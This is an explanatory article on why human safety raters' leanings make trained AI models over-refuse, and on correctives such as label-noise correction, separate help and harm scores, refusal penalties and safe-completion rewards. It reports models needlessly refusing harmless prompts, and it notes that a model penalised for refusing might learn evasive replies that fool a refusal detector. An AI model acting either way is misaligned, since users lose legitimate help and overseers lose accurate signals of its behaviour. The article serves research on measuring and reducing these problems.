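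Exam marking provides the best evidence that training can work. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite research that found few large differences in severity within big pools of trained, experienced markers. But they note that AI developers often hire crowdworkers or temporary staff, who may have less training and motivation. Training also doesn't guarantee calibration, since OpenAI's trained annotators still favoured replies with a US hotline number.

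Developers can also replace a broad question with narrower ones. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, nine models answered ten questions about each comment, from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. All nine were more likely to label a comment "hate speech" than their other answers predicted, but most were less likely than predicted to label it as dehumanising or as a call for violence. They seem to have taken the severe questions literally and applied the general label loosely. The question "Is this answer safe?" probably leaves raters similar room for interpretation.

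Simpler response options also help. On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models did not use the steps between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree" in a sensible order. They still agreed well with one another on violence (0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so checking agreement alone would not have revealed the problem. The human scales for these three questions had also worked poorly, and researchers had already reduced them to two options.

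### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tried several of these methods in mental health, where a bad answer can be fatal. They collected 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to messages from invented users. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the rating scales, discussing what each score meant and practising on examples. Each then rated every answer on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it.

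The ratings were still unreliable. Reliability is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between answers, and 0.40 is a common minimum. Each psychiatrist's average scores appear below, under the priority he or she described in a later interview.

| Factor | Safety first | Therapeutic engagement | Cultural context | Reliability of one rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
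| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.09 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.16 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.19 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.20 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.20 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.26 |
| Actionability | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.27 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.30 |

Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised reliability only to between 0.22 and 0.56. Reliability may have been low partly because few of the answers seemed dangerous. When most answers score above 4 for harm, the real differences between them are small, and even modest disagreements among raters can obscure them. But this doesn't explain the consistent gaps between raters, which reached 1.69 points on boundaries.

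Jafari and colleagues single out suicide and self-harm as the topics with the most disagreement. Ratings differed from their average by 0.598 points for answers that might encourage suicidal thoughts and by 0.566 for self-harm. Disagreement was slightly higher for answers that might reinforce hallucinations, at 0.602, and lowest for ADHD, at 0.461. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, so the psychiatrists disagreed a good deal about every condition.

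The expert who put safety first gave the highest ratings overall. This expert judged answers by whether they could hurt someone, so answers that avoided active harm generally passed even if they offered little therapeutic help. A developer who recruited "safety-first" raters to make a model more cautious might therefore end up with a less cautious one.

An expert's strictness also varied with the factor being rated. The expert who emphasised cultural context was the harshest on boundaries and empathy but gave the highest scores on both harm factors. A 5 on the study's own rubric means no foreseeable harm, so unless this expert misread the scale, he or she saw the least harm. Jafari and colleagues, however, interpret the scores as a sign that the expert saw the most.

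Narrower questions could help with disputes like the one over boundaries. The expert who emphasised cultural context gave a high score only if the model reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The safety-first expert accepted an answer that didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues consider both standards reasonable, but the rubric favours the stricter one, because a score of 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role. A score of 2 is for answers that have no disclaimer and overstep into diagnosis or treatment, so an answer that lacks a disclaimer but doesn't overstep has no obvious score.

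The experts would probably have agreed much more if they had been asked two yes-or-no questions: whether the answer says that it comes from an AI, and whether it recommends professional help. They could still disagree about whether a referral is enough, but the author of the policy could settle that once instead of leaving it to each rater. Dividing a judgement into parts doesn't always work, though. The psychiatrists' scores for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, so the psychiatrists seem to have relied on one overall impression for both.

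A statistical correction would not have fixed the boundary scores. The strictest expert gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers. Adding 1.69 points to each score would make this expert's average equal to the safety-first expert's, but the scores would still barely distinguish one answer from another.

### Does removing inconsistent raters help?

A developer might instead drop the raters whose judgements seem least reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on the data from *PluriHarms*, in which 100 people each rated all 150 prompts. As mentioned earlier, they report that this shifted mean ratings 13 points toward harm and changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

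Both figures probably overstate what the filter does. The 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the pool, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. To measure changes in the verdict, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote. They report in an appendix that the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for another 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine the results of two opposite filters.

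It is also doubtful that the filtered labels are more valid. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues replaced the 15-point threshold from their comparison of similar prompts with a measure of how much a rater's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, relative to random selections of the same rater's scores. But Li and colleagues had deliberately made some prompts more harmful than others, so two prompts on the same theme can deserve very different scores.

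Suppose five prompts about self-harm deserve scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. A rater who gives those scores will look inconsistent, because the five scores vary about as much as that rater's scores do in general. A rater who gives all five an 80 because they mention self-harm will look perfectly consistent, but can't tell a harmful question from a harmless one on the same topic. Filtering on this measure could therefore favour the kind of rater who causes over-refusal. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether filtering improves a reward model.

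Showing raters the same item twice is a better test of reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeated items would expose a rater who clicks at random, but a rater who is always too strict would pass, so the developer would still need test items with known answers.

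### Error or legitimate value?

Li and colleagues think much of the disagreement in *PluriHarms* reflects legitimate differences in values, which calibration could erase. The opposing view is that a rater's job is to apply the policy, so any lean away from it is an error to train out. Similarly, an exam marker who thinks the mark scheme undervalues spelling still has to follow it.

There is a good case for holding safety raters to the same standard. Users and journalists can read and criticise a published policy, but not the unrecorded preferences of a few hundred contractors. Those contractors are rarely a representative sample of any population, so there is little reason to treat their average lean as the public's view.

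Jafari and colleagues are sceptical of further calibration. They argue that longer discussions might only teach experts to conform, and that their psychiatrists disagreed because they had different clinical philosophies, not because they misunderstood the task. One psychiatrist said there is no blood test for a good response. The choice of standard also affects users differently, since strict boundaries may drive away those who have no other support, while loose ones may lead some to mistake a chatbot for a professional. Where judgements vary with background, as they do in DICES, calibration could also override some groups' views more than others'.

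Averaging the ratings still means choosing a standard. The safety-first expert gave 170 answers a 4 for boundaries, and the strictest expert gave 163 of them a 2. For these 163, the average is 3, which under the rubric means a partial disclaimer and slightly too much direction, a description neither expert chose. If the disagreement is left in the training labels, strong optimisation can still turn a 60–40 split into a model that nearly always follows the majority.

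Jafari and colleagues propose that experts state their clinical framework before they start rating, and that developers send the most disputed cases for human review. But the safety-first expert was lenient, so a stated framework is not enough to predict how strict a rater will be. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* instead groups people who rate texts for racism by the patterns in their labels and estimates thresholds within each group. This can reveal distinct perspectives without relying on raters' descriptions of themselves. However, raters who all misread the same instruction would also form a group, so finding a group doesn't show that its members share a value.

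The written policy is a better guide to which leanings are errors. If it clearly settles how to handle a request, training raters to follow it is justified, and those who disagree can object openly. If it is vague or doesn't cover the request, there is nothing to calibrate raters against, and pushing them to agree would impose the view of whoever leads the discussion. The developer should then decide the case and revise the policy.

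A developer could distinguish misunderstanding from disagreement by asking raters what the policy requires and, separately, what they think the model should do. Raters who misstate the policy need training, while those who state it correctly but would do something else disagree with it. That disagreement is worth recording, and if many raters share it, the policy may be wrong. Asking both questions takes longer, so a developer might do it only for the test items.

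## Can training correct a lean that is already in the labels?

Training can correct a lean if the developer already knows its direction and rough size. The developer can't learn either from the labels alone, so every remedy relies on outside information that can also lean, such as trusted labels or a list of prompts the model ought to answer.

### Correcting the labels

Raters with a lean make more mistakes in one direction than in the other. Among pairs where the policy favours answering, let a be the share in which raters wrongly choose the refusal. Among pairs where it favours refusing, let b be the share in which they wrongly choose the answer. Suppose the policy favours refusing in 400 of 1,000 borderline pairs, with a = 30% and b = 5%. Raters then choose the refusal in 380 of those 400 pairs and in 180 of the other 600, so 56% of the labels favour refusing when only 40% should. A developer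 who knows both error rates can recover the true share:

true share = (observed share − a) / (1 − a − b) = (0.56 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 0.40

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), apply the same idea to each label during training. Training minimises a loss, which is a penalty for predictions that don't match the labels. For a label that favours refusing, the corrected loss is

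[(1 − a) × (loss if refusing is right) − b × (loss if answering is right)] / (1 − a − b)

For a label that favours answering, a and b swap places, and so do the two losses. In the example, each answer label counts 1.46 times toward answering and −0.46 times toward refusing. Averaged over many labels, the mistakes cancel out, and training behaves as if every label were correct.

Without the correction, the same error rates act like a shift in criterion. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the best classifiers for the uncorrected and true labels differ only in their thresholds. In the example, the classifier for the uncorrected labels would choose refusal whenever refusing had more than a 31% chance of being right, instead of 50%. Giving each answer label five thirds the weight of a refusal label moves the threshold back to 50%. Reweighting is simpler than the full correction, but it only partly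 restores the reward gap. If refusing is right in 40% of pairs that the reward model can't tell apart, the gap should be −0.41, but reweighting gives −0.27.

The developer still needs the two error rates. Natarajan and colleagues assume known rates in their proofs and tune the rates on held-out data in their experiments. If the whole pool of raters leans, someone else has to label the held-out data, such as the people who wrote the policy, because the pool's own labels would favour a model that copies the lean. With 100 trusted pairs in which answering is right, the developer can estimate a 30% error rate to within about 5 points. Estimating that error rate at 35% would give a corrected share of 35% instead of 40%.

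Some methods try to avoid the need for trusted labels. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) describes several that estimate the error rates from the noisy labels, and *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) proposes a loss that doesn't require those rates. Such methods instead need assumptions about the data, often that some items clearly belong to one class. Raters probably make the fewest mistakes on those items, so a developer who estimated the error rates from them would underestimate the lean on borderline requests.

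The formula also assumes that raters are equally likely to mislabel every pair with the same correct label. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) counts errors that vary from item to item among the more realistic kinds. Suppose the 30% error rate is an average of 50% for questions about weapons and 10% for everything else, and that refusing is right in 40% of pairs in each group. Correcting both groups with the average rate would give estimates that refusing is right in 58% of weapons pairs and 22% of the rest. The overall lean would be gone, but the model would still be too cautious about weapons and would now be too permissive about everything else.

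### Separate scores for help and harm

A rater who has to choose between a refusal and a helpful but risky answer must decide how much risk the help is worth. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) removed that decision by having raters judge harm and helpfulness separately. Its crowdworkers, more than 70 in all, checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers to each prompt once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Under these rules, detailed instructions for making methamphetamine count as both very helpful and extremely harmful. In the project's first two weeks, workers had judged safety and ranked the answers in a single step. They disagreed with the researchers so often, particularly over topics such as gun control, that much of the ranking data was unusable. Splitting the task raised agreement by about 15%.

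Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a chatbot on labels of this kind. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings and a cost model from the harm labels, with a cost above zero meaning that an answer is harmful. In the form given by *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a later variant, the chatbot learns to

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ d

where the developer chooses the limit d. During training, the algorithm subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward, raising the multiple while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it once the cost is below.

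After three rounds of training, Dai and colleagues' model gave harmful responses to 2.45% of the test prompts, down from 53.08%, and human judges also found it more helpful. Raters agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. But Dai and colleagues did not report a separate refusal rate for harmless requests, so their results don't show whether over-refusal rose or fell.

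*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) compared separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness with single preferences on three Llama models. With separate labels, the trained models beat their starting versions on helpfulness 87% to 88% of the time, against 81% to 84% with single preferences. Harmlessness improved by 5 to 6 points for two of the models and hardly at all for the third. The two groups of models also used different training algorithms, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

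When helpfulness and harm are scored separately, whoever sets the harm limit d decides the trade-off between them instead of the raters, and can publish the limit and change it. The raters still decide what counts as harm. If cautious raters add b to every answer's harm score, the constraint becomes average harm score + b ≤ d, which is the same as a limit of d − b. A developer who knows b can raise the limit by that amount, but one who doesn't will enforce a stricter limit than intended. If the raters exaggerate only the harm of answers about drugs, no single limit will correct the error.

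In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, the cost model's zero point fell between the grades annotators counted as unsafe and those they counted as safe. Ji and colleagues present this as evidence that the cost model works. The result shows that the model reproduced the annotators' threshold, but that threshold could be too strict or too lenient.

A limit on the average cost is also a loose constraint. If the limit is zero, an answer with a cost of 9 is acceptable as long as nine others each have a cost of −1. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that replace the average with stronger conditions, such as a constraint on the whole distribution of costs. Its own method applies the trade-off while a trained model generates an answer, without changing the model's parameters.

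Training on the harm labels alone can cause over-refusal even if the labels are right. In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (2025), Zhou, Ji and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the safety preferences in *PKU-SafeRLHF* with an ordinary reward model. The chatbot began giving stock refusals, and its average helpfulness score dropped from −2.65 to −12.23. The researchers then used the same preferences to train a reward model that rewrites poor answers into better ones, and rewarded the chatbot token by token for matching the rewrites. With this method, the helpfulness score fell only to −4.03, and the win rate for safety against the starting model was 81%, compared with 60% for the ordinary method. Since both methods used the same preferences, some of the refusals must have come from how coarsely the ordinary reward model summarised those preferences.

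### A penalty that stops refusals from growing

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that acts on the reward. It is the smallest change to ordinary training that stops a behaviour from becoming more common than it was in the starting model. They designed it for sycophancy, but it applies equally to refusing harmless prompts. In that case, the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of every refusal of a prompt that the policy says to answer:

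λ = max{0, (1/β) × ln(M_refuse / M_answer)}

M_refuse is the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's refusals of the prompt, and M_answer is the same average over its compliant answers.

If all refusals get one score and all compliant answers get a lower one, the penalty equals the reward gap between them. In the earlier example, training at β = 10 raised the refusal rate from 20% to 94%. Subtracting the gap of 0.405 from each refusal's score would have kept the rate at 20%.

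When answers vary in quality, the penalty also depends on optimisation strength (β). Suppose every refusal scores 0.4, while half the compliant answers score 0 and the other half 0.6. Refusals score higher on average, and at β = 1 the penalty is 0.06. At β = 10 no penalty is needed, because training shifts the model toward the answers that score 0.6, which makes refusals rarer.

The developer needs to know which prompts the model should answer and be able to detect refusals reliably, but doesn't need to know which raters caused the problem. Shapira and colleagues warn that training against a detector may teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes. A chatbot penalised for refusing could learn to give evasive replies that the detector counts as answers.

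The starting rate may be wrong. If the model needlessly refuses 80% of some group of prompts before preference training, the penalty allows it to continue. A larger penalty could lower the rate to a chosen target. By the same algebra, reducing the rate in the example from 20% to 2% at β = 10 would take a penalty of 0.66 instead of 0.405. The developer would then have to decide what the rate should be, which the original formula doesn't require.

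Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all of them. It holds the average refusal rate steady, but refusals can still rise on some prompts and fall on others. They haven't tested the correction in training. The nearest practical evidence on refusal comes from OpenAI, which added rules to an over-cautious reward model. This reduced over-refusal, but without any guarantee that the change was the smallest possible.

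### Retraining on needlessly refused prompts

A developer can also take a model that already refuses too much and train it further on the prompts it wrongly refuses. In *POROver*, Karaman, Zabir and colleagues (2024) gave a safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B harmless prompts from OR-Bench, leaving out those used for testing. Whenever the model refused, its refusal became the rejected answer in a preference pair. GPT-4o wrote eight replies to the same prompt, and the most helpful one that wasn't a refusal became the preferred answer. They added pairs for toxic prompts, in which the safest reply was preferred to the least safe one, and trained the model with direct preference optimisation.

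| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench: harmless prompts refused | 42.4% | 17.9% |
| OR-Bench: toxic prompts answered unsafely | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| XSTest: harmless prompts refused | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| XSTest: toxic prompts answered unsafely | 2.5% | 2.5% |

If every safe response to a toxic prompt counts as a refusal, the OR-Bench figures imply that the model's sensitivity (d') rose from 2.4 to 3.0 and its criterion (c) moved from −1.0 to −0.6. So the model became less cautious and better at telling toxic prompts from harmless ones. The figures may slightly overstate the model's safety, because the classifier Llama Guard 2 both selected the toxic training pairs and judged the test responses.

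Without the toxic pairs, safety declined significantly and usefulness hardly improved. Karaman and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to comply with everything.

The method doesn't require estimating the original raters' lean, but it adds the leans of other judges. In OR-Bench, a panel of three models classifies prompts as harmless or not, and GPT-4 Turbo classifies replies as refusals or not. Cui and colleagues, who built OR-Bench, expect models to answer even borderline prompts, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. Some of the new pairs may therefore train the model to answer prompts it should refuse under a developer's policy.

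Better demonstrations had already made a larger difference than the retraining did. An earlier version of the model, trained on 2,000 safe replies written by GPT-3.5, refused 88.9% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. The version trained on 20,000 GPT-4o replies was about as safe but refused 42.4%, which is the starting point in the table.

*EVOREFUSE* (2025) produces more informative prompts by repeatedly rewriting harmless ones to make them more likely to provoke a refusal. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 examples built this way reduced over-refusal by about 30% with imitation and 46% with direct preference optimisation, while maintaining safety. Chen and colleagues instead change the training updates, removing a component that raises the model's preference for refusing. They prove that, under a stated condition, a small update then increases that preference less than it otherwise would. Their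 method limits how far refusals spread to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but it can't identify which borderline labels were wrong.

### Judging the content instead of the refusal

All these methods still treat refusing and answering as the main alternatives. OpenAI changed that choice when it trained GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem using a request for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a firework material from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

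In safe-completion training, models grade each response from 0 to 1 for safety, meaning how well it follows the policy, and from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. The reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

A seriously unsafe response scores zero, however helpful it is. A bare refusal scores low, but one that explains why and offers useful alternatives can still score well. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing so that the test is now whether the response would meaningfully help someone do harm, rather than whether the user wanted instructions.

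Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training in two otherwise matched models. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe on the rest. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

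The failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. Those two models differ in many other ways, but the matched pair also showed a shift toward milder failures.

The reported gains in helpfulness are harder to interpret. On malicious prompts, the matched safe-completion model scored more than one point higher on a four-point scale, but on that scale a hard refusal gets the lowest score and safety advice gets the next one up. Replacing hard refusals with advice therefore raises the score by a point even if the user gets nothing they asked for. On harmless prompts, where over-refusal matters, the gain was small.

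A lean can reappear in how much detail the graders allow. Suppose a model can respond to a borderline request in three ways, and three graders agree on how helpful each response is but not on how safe it is. The table shows each grader's safety score and the resulting reward.

| Response | Helpfulness | Cautious grader | Middle grader | Permissive grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.3 | 1.0 → 0.30 | 1.0 → 0.30 | 1.0 → 0.30 |
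| General overview | 0.6 | 0.45 → 0.27 | 0.9 → 0.54 | 1.0 → 0.60 |
| Full detail | 1.0 | 0.1 → 0.10 | 0.4 → 0.40 | 0.7 → 0.70 |

The cautious grader trains the model to refuse, the middle one to give an overview and the permissive one to give full detail. A milder lean would make the overview less or more detailed without changing the refusal rate, so a test that counts refusals would not detect it.

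OpenAI's policy leaves graders room for such a lean. For example, it permits only broad overviews of the methods car thieves commonly use, and graders must decide what counts as broad. They must also make a yes-or-no decision about intent, because the model must refuse if the user clearly intends harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed. Yuan and colleagues say that the classifier they used to sort test prompts by intent leaned conservative and labeled some ambiguous prompts malicious. If the graders used in training had a similar lean, the model would learn to refuse some of those prompts outright.

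*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader move in post-training research from bare refusals toward explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method makes responses more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses, so a model that refuses too often would presumably still do so, but more helpfully. Users tend to mind partial answers less than refusals, so they may complain less, which could make excessive caution harder to notice.

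A developer could look for a lean in the level of detail by having the people who wrote the policy list, for each test prompt, the facts a good answer may include and those it should withhold. A model that gives four of ten permitted facts and none of the forbidden ones is too cautious, even though it never refused.
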